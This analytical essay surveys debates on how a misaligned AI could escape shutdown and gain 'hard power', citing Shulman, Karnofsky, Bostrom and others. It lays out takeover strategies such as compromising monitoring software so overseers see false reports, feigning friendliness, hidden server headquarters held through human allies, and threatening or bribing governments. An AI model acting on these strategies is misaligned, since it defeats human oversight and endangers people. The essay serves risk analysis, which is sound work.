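# How an AI's cognitive advantage could become physical power that people cannot switch off

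## What hard power means and why software on servers lacks it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and the most capable ones run on specialised chips in large data centers. People own those buildings, supply them with electricity and can switch them off. Researchers have debated for more than a decade whether this control would still protect people from an AI that was much better than humans at research, planning, programming and persuasion. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run consequences of advanced AI, said in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that such an AI might control everything inside its servers, but people could still physically destroy the servers. The AI would lack hard power, which Shulman defined as the "ability to say nope to any human interference or objection".

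The problem presupposes a large *cognitive advantage*. An AI has one if it is much better than people at mental work, and so does a population of AI systems that are each only about as good as a person, provided there are far more of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how large such a population could be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. By using that much computation again, a company could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10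 percent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are rough, but the estimate illustrates how AI systems could hold a cognitive advantage without any one of them being a genius.

Even that much thinking does not protect an AI from someone with access to its power supply. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model, but only with enough chips. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights fill 80 terabytes. The leading chips of the time held 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so one working copy would need 500 to 1,000 of them. Few sites have that many chips, and those sites are easy to identify, so he expected AI to be most vulnerable in the earliest phases, although better software could later fit many of the same abilities into smaller models. The *vulnerable period* is the whole time during which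 an AI has a large cognitive advantage and people can still destroy or switch off its servers.

Shulman named two ways an AI could escape this vulnerability. It could become independent of people, or it could gain control of human society. Either would be enough, because people can threaten an AI with shutdown only while it depends on hardware within their reach and they are free to act against that hardware. An independent AI would have machinery that could power, repair and replace its servers without human labour, so destroying the known data centers would no longer stop it. If an AI controlled society, its servers might be just as fragile as before, but the people who could order or carry out their destruction would obey the AI or be powerless. Shulman gives the example of a government that gives an order to its largely automated military and finds that the order has no effect.

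Hard power in this sense requires less than a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* as superiority large enough for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. An AI could be safe from interference without dominating anyone. Karnofsky compares such an AI to the many relatively small countries that others hesitate to attack.

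### Losing the software before losing anything else

Shulman's account of how an AI might get through the vulnerable period has four stages.

1. People lose effective control of the software that trains, monitors and restrains the AI, perhaps without knowing it. The AI need not escape for this to happen. Copying its weights to outside machines is one possibility, but it could also take over the servers where its developers already run it, and stay there.
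2. Its cognitive resources grow. People who believe that all is well go on supplying chips, electricity and new data centers, and they use the AI's help to design its successors.
3. It gains some leverage over the outside world while its servers are still vulnerable. Since it owns little, Shulman expected it to favour whatever depends on knowledge more than on large stocks of equipment. It might also make no open move at all and wait, unless delay carried dangers of its own, such as discovery or replacement by a newer generation of AI.
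4. It becomes independent of people or gains control of their society, and the threat of shutdown ends.

Shulman argues that people would decisively lose control at the start of an AI takeover, before any visible conflict. An AI that is directing robots against people, or that has taken over a state, has been doing things for some time that its trainers would have penalised had they seen them, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls are programs that run on computers. They include the procedure that adjusts the model's weights in response to human feedback, the tools for inspecting its inner workings, and any lie detector that researchers might one day build. A capable enough AI might compromise those computers or might have helped to design them. The people in charge would then see only what the compromised machines report. Shulman compares this to a Potemkin village.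 Diseases get cured, the safety tests come back clean, and governments that fear falling behind their rivals order more of the same AI.

His wording is loose when he says that people lose their hard power over the AI once the software controls are gone, because he says later in the conversation that they could still destroy the servers. The two statements are consistent if what people lose is knowledge, so that they can still switch the AI off but see no reason to.

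Much then depends on the deception being complete. Shulman assumed that all the AI systems that could report on one another would share an interest in a takeover and be able to coordinate, but he acknowledged that their position would be hard. Training pushes a model towards producing whatever its human evaluators rate highly, which would include good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion and identifiable evidence of a conspiracy. He remarked that no human coup ever had to work under such a constraint. He also thought that early systems might not develop hostile motives, and that people might get enough useful safety research from untrustworthy systems to correct them before they broke free. He saw the speed of AI progress and the poor state of computer security, which he judged far worse than physical security, as reasons a takeover was more likely. In 2023 he put the overall chance of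 a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, whereas in the 2000s he might have said 10 percent.

### Could it succeed, and would it try?

That estimate combines two questions that much of the literature keeps separate, whether an AI could take over if it tried and whether it would want to. The debate about hard power is almost entirely about the first. It assumes a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend, and which would take over if it could. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He defends starting from this assumption by pointing out that few existing things could end civilization if they tried. If AI would be one of them, he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who say it is safe.

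Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He grants that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would probably still find a way to secure property out of reach of shutdown. He calls the appendix in which he spells this out "necessarily speculative". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is more categorical. It argues that it is a fallacy to think people could pull the plug on a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and that the only chance to stop one would come before it reached that level. The argument rests partly on the analogies that small children could not control an adult and gorillas could not control humans. These analogies leave out that the AI, unlike the adult or the humans, would depend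 for its existence on machinery owned by those trying to control it.

The standard argument about motive is that money, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI with badly chosen goals would tend to seek them. Rendall and colleagues find this argument forceful but still consider it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. The experimental evidence is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and concluded that together they make loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the studies found warning signs, but they tested models from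 mid-2025 or earlier, in artificial settings whose results may not carry over to real use. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about.

The two questions are partly connected, though. An AI that expected to fail would have a reason to behave, and Karnofsky himself pictures dangerous systems as mostly cooperating until they see a real chance of winning. But Rendall and colleagues describe how the off switch could also provoke conflict. While people can still shut an AI down, they fear that it will get the upper hand and the AI anticipates their fear, so each side may have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

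### What people would lose

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over society against people's will. *Loss of control* is broader and covers any situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Uuk and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which the AI works against oversight, from a passive one, in which people delegate so many decisions that they can no longer follow them. Hard power matters mainly for the active form. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the idea further by defining control as setting and achieving goals, so people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

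The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025) that most writers skip the step of showing that an AI with hard power would disempower people. He distinguishes power *over* others from power *to* do things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing, as when a researcher becomes rich by curing cancer and patients benefit too. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns only power to do things, so it does not by itself show that people would end up with less power.

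Bales then describes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves because they lack food, shelter or social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its say in where civilization goes. This could happen even to people who live comfortably, as in his example of humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy.

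Of Shulman's two ways out of the vulnerable period, control of society is what Bales calls power over people, while independence is, on its face, only power to do things. An AI that people could not shut down might in principle leave them alone, though much would depend on its goals. Bales thinks an AI could end up taking what people need to live if its goals were very broad, reached far into the future and could always be furthered with more resources. An AI with modest goals would have modest needs.

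Bales adds that an AI has reason to seek power over people only if it is strong enough to get it and still weak enough to need their labour or fear their interference. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. If Shulman is right about the vulnerable period, this zone exists, since an AI at that point would need human technicians and fear human shutdown. Even then, force might be a poor choice, because people would retaliate with the help of whatever AI they still controlled, and an AI might get more from them by trade. Bales regards the matter as unsettled and leans towards scepticism about takeover.

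Meanwhile, AI's cognitive advantage has become less hypothetical. Public models are rapidly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research, according to an update from the AI evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long human testers take to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could manage doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. They designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, barring a substantial deliberate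 slowdown, a company in 2027 would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

Published views differ on how such an advantage might become hard power. One view is that a superintelligence would design and make its own physical tools. Another is that it would gain control through people, by persuading, paying or threatening them. A third is that people would build the machines themselves, for profit or defence, and the AI would only have to wait. The sceptical view is that cognitive advantage does not convert easily into physical power. Which view is closest to the truth depends on when AI could sustain itself without human labour, whether people could shut it down in time, and how far AI can already influence people and computer networks.

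## The view that a superintelligence would make its own physical tools

An AI that could invent its own physical tools might be vulnerable for only a very short time. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make. He thought it would be better at research than any person, and possibly better than all people together, so he expected it to quickly develop any technology people can already foresee and many they have not thought of. He also thought that reaching human-level AI would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last step might take days rather than years.

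Fast invention would not help an AI much if every invention needed new mines, factories and power plants. The argument therefore relies on fast-replicating engineered systems, hypothetical technologies that could copy themselves under computer control. Carl Shulman, who does not rely on them in his own account, told Patel that they appeal because the main challenge is designing such a system. Once the first one exists, it produces more of itself, so supply chains matter much less. An AI with one could acquire large physical means without first building an industry.

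Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a stronger version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their best guess, quoted in Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", leaving people in the position of the Aztecs facing guns. They add in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, that a superintelligence might not need robots and that a couple of human assistants could be enough.

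Quirk calls the chapter a strong one but doubts an earlier step in the book's argument, where the AI becomes smarter and "invents new options for itself". He does not think the book shows that an AI would make the leap of creativity this requires. Others doubt that the technology would be so strange. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy production, for example, so well that they will probably have at least considered whatever a superintelligence builds. But people can consider a machine for decades without being able to build it or defend against it. Bostrom's argument also works if the AI builds only things that people have already imagined.

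### One ability that could produce the others

Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes their uses roughly as follows.

| Superpower | What it would be useful for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
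| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on its other aims |

An ability counts as a "superpower" here only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so an AI that was merely the best hacker in the world would not have the hacking superpower. An AI with the technology superpower could, by definition, out-invent everyone else put together. The definition does not specify how an AI would gain such an ability or how much physical work its inventions would require.

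Bostrom suggests that an AI could start with a narrow set of skills and use them to produce the rest. Skill at AI research is the clearest case, because an AI that is very good at designing AI systems could build the social or strategic skills it lacks into itself or a successor. His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, it becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps gains every superpower it did not already have. In the third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the fourth.

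An AI that becomes very good at AI research might not become very good at everything else. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things requires practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. A model that learned more from each example would not solve this, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist. Somebody would have to produce them by putting AI to work in the real world, which would probably be slow and expensive, according to the essay. If so, an AI could have the first superpower in the table for some time before it had the fifth.

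The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed a different premise, that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, so a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A commenter in the reading group suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at storing and passing on knowledge, not because individuals got cleverer. This weakens Bostrom's analogy, but it is not a reason to doubt that AI in particular could become powerful, since software can copy what it has learned exactly.

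### The chess argument and Shulman's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which technology a superintelligence would invent. They distinguish "hard calls", such as how events unfold, from "easy calls" about where they end. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an ice cube in a cup of water, which will predictably melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Anyone can likewise predict that a person will lose to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, although predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares extend this confidence to an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human", because it could copy itself, think faster than people and work without rest.

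Shulman accepts that people cannot foresee a superintelligence's best plan, but he thinks they should still describe a possible one. He told Patel that if an outcome is likely, it should not be very hard to produce "coherent rough outlines" of how it could happen. He compares this to sampling from a probability distribution. If a large share of possible futures contain a takeover, a person who imagines a few futures in detail should soon come across one that does.

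When Patel answered with the chess argument, Shulman said that the chess example supports his own view. A weaker player can explain that strong players build up a better position and later convert it into captures, even if he cannot name the moves. Similarly, people can describe the channels open to an AI and ask how much it would achieve if it did as well as the most effective humans, which gives a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the first part of the interview, Shulman likewise did not assume that AI minds would be hugely better than human ones in kind. He assumed they would have human abilities, far more training, greater speed and the ability to copy themselves.

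This method explains why Shulman puts little weight on fast-replicating systems. He says they may be feasible, and that they would make a takeover much easier than in the scenarios he describes. But many people doubt they would work, and he thought public debate lacked a concrete account of a takeover that did not depend on them. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it first appears. He thinks the technology they describe would be enough to give an AI hard power, but argues that an AI could gain hard power without it.

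Chess also differs from the vulnerable period because both players begin with equal pieces. A blogger who writes as titotal, a casual player rated about 1,100, tested unequal starts against the chess engine Stockfish. He put his chance of winning a normal game at one in a million or less. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* he reports that he won about 2 percent of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without both bishops, and about 90 percent when it started without its queen. He lost every game when it gave up only a knight, but he found that a grandmaster had won 80 percent of the time with that advantage against another engine, Komodo. The experiment was small, but it shows that a large enough advantage in pieces can overcome a huge difference in skill, and that better players need a smaller advantage.

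People would begin the vulnerable period with an enormous material advantage, since they own the servers and the power supply, but chess gives us no way to convert that advantage into a number of queens. An AI could also win despite having weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges even though it can beat any human. The chess analogy fails most clearly on invention, which is the point that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a superintelligence to make new physical tools, which would reduce the value of whatever people held at the start, but a chess player can't invent a new piece during the game.

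*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes a way to test that expectation. A researcher would choose one technology, state how many AI systems there are and what they can do, and estimate how long those systems would need to build it. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably could not, the dispute would narrow to what greater intelligence adds. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such work, on energy production, so the confidence on both sides rests on very little engineering analysis.

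### Whether thinking can replace experiment

The view depends on how much of invention is thinking. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another entry on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 1.2 hours, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

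The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If a share *w* of the time is spent waiting for physical results and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the project takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k* of its original time. However large *k* is, the project can't run more than 1/*w* times as fast. If a fifth of the original time is spent waiting, even instant thought would make the project only five times as fast.

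Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that *w* is not fixed. A better thinker may see that old observations already contain the answer, or may find a faster test. It could also run many rough tests at once, or one complicated test whose results people could not interpret. If it could not decide between several theories, it could build a device that works whichever of them is true. They say the makers of GPS satellites did something similar by including two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

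Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical case is Einstein. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained a motion of Mercury that Newton's theory got wrong. The example shows that a great deal can follow from few observations, but those observations existed only because astronomers had spent generations measuring the planets. For a technology unlike anything people have built, the relevant measurements may be missing. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* raises the same difficulty about skills.

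Their other examples are weaker than the argument needs. People expected the Human Genome Project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and researchers finished it two years early and $300 million under budget. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows that clever people can speed up slow work, but the project still took 13 years. Space probes show that engineers think harder and test less when each trial is expensive. But the book also uses space probes to warn how hard it is to get things right the first time, and Adler mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its makers did not fully anticipate conditions on arrival. A superintelligence might make fewer such mistakes, but the example does not show that it could do without trials. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were defending their own AI work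 against its critics, complain more generally that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Some systems are unpredictable however good the theory is. A reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* gives the example of the weather a year from now, where small measurement errors grow so fast that a much smarter forecaster would do hardly any better than an ordinary one. The reader concludes that greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but might not decide a single contest. This is a strong point against an AI that had to forecast a conflict in detail. It is weaker against an AI that invents tools, because an inventor can choose designs that behave predictably.

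The evidence from AI itself is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have learned to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation, so computation can replace many physical trials where people know the relevant physics well enough to simulate it. Shulman told Patel that he expected AI to work on self-driving cars mostly in simulation, but then to run many real cars at once to collect the missing data. He also noted that turning a new chip design into a finished chip takes a few months, whereas better software improves every existing chip immediately.

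AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that AI systems were already solving advanced problems in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment, so an AI can try thousands of arguments and discard the bad ones with almost no wait, which means *w* in the formula is close to zero. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can reason and find new ideas, which partly answers Quirk's doubt about creativity, but it is poor evidence about how many trials a new physical technology would need. A more direct test would be to compare how many trials AI and human scientists need to get the same new device working.

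Epoch AI's historical examples suggest that turning a correct idea into a working machine can take a long time. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked predictions that had come true, and nobody knows how much of the delay a superintelligence could have avoided. Much of it may have come from a lack of money and interest, and an AI that controlled few resources would face that problem too.

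If physical trials did take months or years, the AI would be vulnerable for longer than Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The extra time would help people only if they recognised the danger before it ran out, and the AI in the third phase of Bostrom's scenario would be trying to keep them from recognising it.

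## The view that control would be won through people

An AI that had to wait years for its own inventions could use human labour in the meantime, since anyone who can communicate can hire, persuade or threaten people to do physical work. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilization on Earth and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, and should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

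Shulman discusses this possibility at more length in one of his scenarios, where AI systems attempt a takeover before people have built many robots that the AIs could control.

### Means that need more knowledge than equipment

Shulman told Patel that an AI with great thinking power but almost no property would prefer methods that require great expertise but few machines. A conventional army, by contrast, needs factories, fuel and soldiers however clever its generals are.

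He and Karnofsky describe roughly the same methods. An AI could earn or steal money and pay people to do physical work. It could recruit helpers, only some of whom would know they were working for an AI. It could offer governments technology in return for land, labour and protection. It could threaten societies or their leaders to stop them from interfering.

Shulman thinks these tools could add up to a decisive advantage, though no single one would be enough. When Patel pointed out that the financial system is slow and often requires someone to turn up in person, Shulman agreed that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He thought the money would still matter because it could pay people for smaller jobs. He was also cautious about propaganda, since people resist persuasion, and said that none of these tools was a "magic weapon". Recruiting people would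 also risk exposure, because anyone who knowingly helped might go to the police, and an AI would need secrecy most while it was weakest.

### A headquarters safe from shutdown

Karnofsky imagines that people have put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy, but most of the servers are in a few places. If everyone could see that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down those places and drastically reduce the number of AIs.

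Losing their servers would be fatal to the AIs in Karnofsky's argument, because he assumes only that they have roughly human abilities. Their advantage over people is their number, which they can't maintain without servers. He therefore concludes that they would need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. A superintelligence with Bostrom's "superpowers" might survive without one.

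Such a headquarters could look ordinary at first. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond if a human ally officially owned the site. Later, it might have enough allies and destructive potential that people would hesitate to attack it even after finding it. They might know that AIs there were gathering resources and behaving badly, yet still be unsure how serious the threat was.

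The headquarters would be in most danger between these two stages, if people discovered it before it could deter them. Karnofsky does not estimate how long that interval would last. He thinks a large population of AIs might fit into a fairly small space or spread over several sites. Shulman's point that people could easily find the chips counts against this.

Building very few AIs might not prevent the problem. Karnofsky borrows Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Computing power would be plentiful and few AIs would be competing for it, so a single AI that escaped human control could multiply once human allies rented servers for it.

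Another objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help if the AIs side with each other against people. His reply is correct if AIs everywhere would coordinate, as he assumes. But if even some capable AIs stayed loyal to people, they could help look for a headquarters.

### Why a government might not attack

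Shulman describes how an AI could deter a government that has discovered its misbehaviour and can still destroy its servers. If the AI could credibly threaten to kill most of the country's citizens, he says, it would be dealing with that government as one superpower deals with another. Patel asked whether a government might accept even terrible losses rather than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which they might catch up with the AI, or its promises of good treatment might turn out to be true.

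During the vulnerable period, an AI would still need human workers to maintain its servers, so carrying out the threat would probably destroy the AI too. The threat could still work, since nuclear powers deter each other with threats that would be suicidal to carry out, and an AI that expected to be shut down anyway would have little to lose. Shulman adds that an AI might not care whether particular copies of it survived, as long as some did and had the means to rebuild industry. He concedes that such means would be "a very extreme technological demand", and people would have a deterrent too until an AI had them.

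The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, analyses conflicts of this kind with the bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a stock of resources. War gives each side a chance of winning everything but destroys some of the resources, so some way of dividing them would be better for both sides than fighting. To take invented numbers, suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, and both do better under any deal that gives each of them more than that.

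Goldstein argues that such deals could fail for several reasons when one side is an AI. The two sides might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure. If the AI had no cities of its own, they might also lack the shared limits that restrain human wars, such as sparing cities. The most serious problem for Shulman's scenario is that the AI's power would be growing. Suppose in the example its chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. Fighting will then be worth 80 percent to the AI, so people can expect no more than 20 percent from any later deal. Unless people care mainly about the coming year, they do better to fight now, while fighting is still worth 40 percent to them.

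Shulman himself says that a threat of mass harm would not be enough to take over everything. It would hold off many countermeasures while the AI built up robots and infrastructure that could survive without people, but the AI would still need people until that work was finished. A government that understood this would know that waiting made it weaker. On Goldstein's analysis, governments would therefore have a reason to attack early, if they recognised what was happening and believed that they would survive the attack.

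### Would any government be foolish enough to help?

Shulman thinks that an AI could also offer rewards. The states most willing to deal with it would be those that had fallen behind in AI and feared the countries ahead of them. Such a state could supply workers and sites for robots or server farms under the AI's control, in return for technology that helped it catch up. He suggests that what the AI had to offer might be worth as much as the planet. The state would have reason to distrust the AI, so the AI might begin by providing things whose benefits the state could check immediately.

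Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He could imagine an AI deceiving a government by posing as a human group, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse an open bargain. "One might hope that", Shulman replied, but he said an AI could argue that it had no wish to harm humanity, that treating its partners well afterwards would require little sacrifice, and that refusing would achieve nothing if another country accepted. The AI might also back its offer with threats, and it might negotiate better than any human politician.

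Patel then gave an example that supports Shulman's case. He said that Lyndon Johnson convinced shrewd Southern conservatives for decades that he was their ally and that their cause depended on making him president. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected.

The argument that another state will accept an AI's offer if one refuses holds even if every state acts sensibly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies a formal model of bargaining between people and AI. In one result, an AI needs something that any of several identical groups could supply. The groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would have been without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. They could hold out for more if they acted as a single seller. Applied to Shulman's case, this means that states competing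 for the AI's business would have little power over the terms, even if together they controlled everything it needed.

But the same paper gives a state a reason to refuse. Like Goldstein, Mohseni finds that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. A government could foresee that the AI would have no need to honour the bargain once its robots were running. The government's decision would depend on how soon it expected the benefits and whether it believed its rivals would hold back. Real states also differ as suppliers, since few can provide advanced chips. Patel's objection is therefore strongest if governments have agreed in advance to refuse such offers and can check that the others are doing so. Shulman also thought the great powers had an obvious interest in reassuring one another, and his scenario assumes they have failed to do so.

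### What the conquest of the Aztec empire shows

Shulman's main historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local peoples did most of the fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had made the comparison in 2020 in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the attacking force. The Spaniards later broke the treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

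In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a military takeover is largely a matter of convincing people to obey, and that each victory brings allies for the next battle. He argues that the Spaniards had better technology than the Aztecs, but not by enough to explain their success. He thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy because of their experience in earlier conquests. An AI might likewise take over with abilities only somewhat better than those of its opponents. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them that ends with the advisers as the real rulers.

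Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the essay that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed many of the Aztecs and broken their army's chain of command. He noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans, unlike the Aztecs, had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best reply is the case of Afonso, a Portuguese commander who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only the ports, a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

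In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without thousands of local allies, but argues that Spanish technology kept those allies on Cortés's side. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and made peace after he burned more than ten of their villages. Later the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many allies withdrew. These allies came back after another ship arrived with gunpowder and crossbows. Townsend considers the ships more important than any weapons or horses the Spaniards had with them, because ships could keep bringing reinforcements.

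If she is right, the analogy is much less favourable to an AI without machines. Cortés had something like Karnofsky's headquarters from the beginning, since Spain lay across an ocean that the Aztecs could not cross, but the AI's servers would be on its opponents' territory. Kokotajlo says that a takeover by a slightly superior AI becomes even more plausible if the conquistadors had no special cunning. This does not follow if horses, steel and ships made up for that lack, because the AI would not have those physical advantages. It might still attract allies by giving them better technology, but the allies would then hold the equipment.

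Other recent work puts local leaders at the centre of events. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a review of Matthew Restall's book of the same title, the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that the Tlaxcalans chose Cortés's route to the capital and used the Spaniards in a massacre of enemies of Tlaxcala on the way. Restall describes the final siege as a war among local noble factions that the Spaniards did not control. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Jason Dyck (2024) calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. He reports that Restall has come to regret the phrase "native allies", since local leaders often made the alliances themselves.

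On this reading, Cortés is poor evidence for the power of a brilliant manipulator. The outcome is still troubling, because people pursuing their own aims ended up under foreign rule. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcalans expected something better because the region's empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and left local politics alone. Spain, however, was starting to govern its subjects directly. The Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades, so joining the newcomers was a reasonable gamble, and they did keep partial self-rule for the rest of the century. But they misjudged what kind of power they were helping. A government could make the same mistake about an AI without being stupid in Patel's sense.

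### Holding a population under control

Winning a war does not always bring control. Patel pointed out that the Taliban in Afghanistan fought with rifles designed decades earlier and still outlasted the United States, and that the Vietcong did much the same. Shulman replied that American technology could destroy any fixed position in both wars. But the Americans could not suppress local violence by people who lived among the population while staying within the ethical, legal and reputational limits they worked under.

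He thinks an AI would be especially strong at this. Occupying armies have too few people to watch everyone, but an AI with abundant cognitive labour could interpret recordings from the cameras and microphones already in billions of phones and notice a rebellion as it formed. He concludes that insurgency is not a way to avoid an AI takeover, and that people would have to prevent the takeover much earlier. He notes that human authorities could misuse the same ability.

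In his reply, he explains how an AI could keep control after a government had surrendered and the AI had military dominance over the territory, but not how it would reach that position. During the vulnerable period, people could still attack the computers that analysed the recordings, among other targets.

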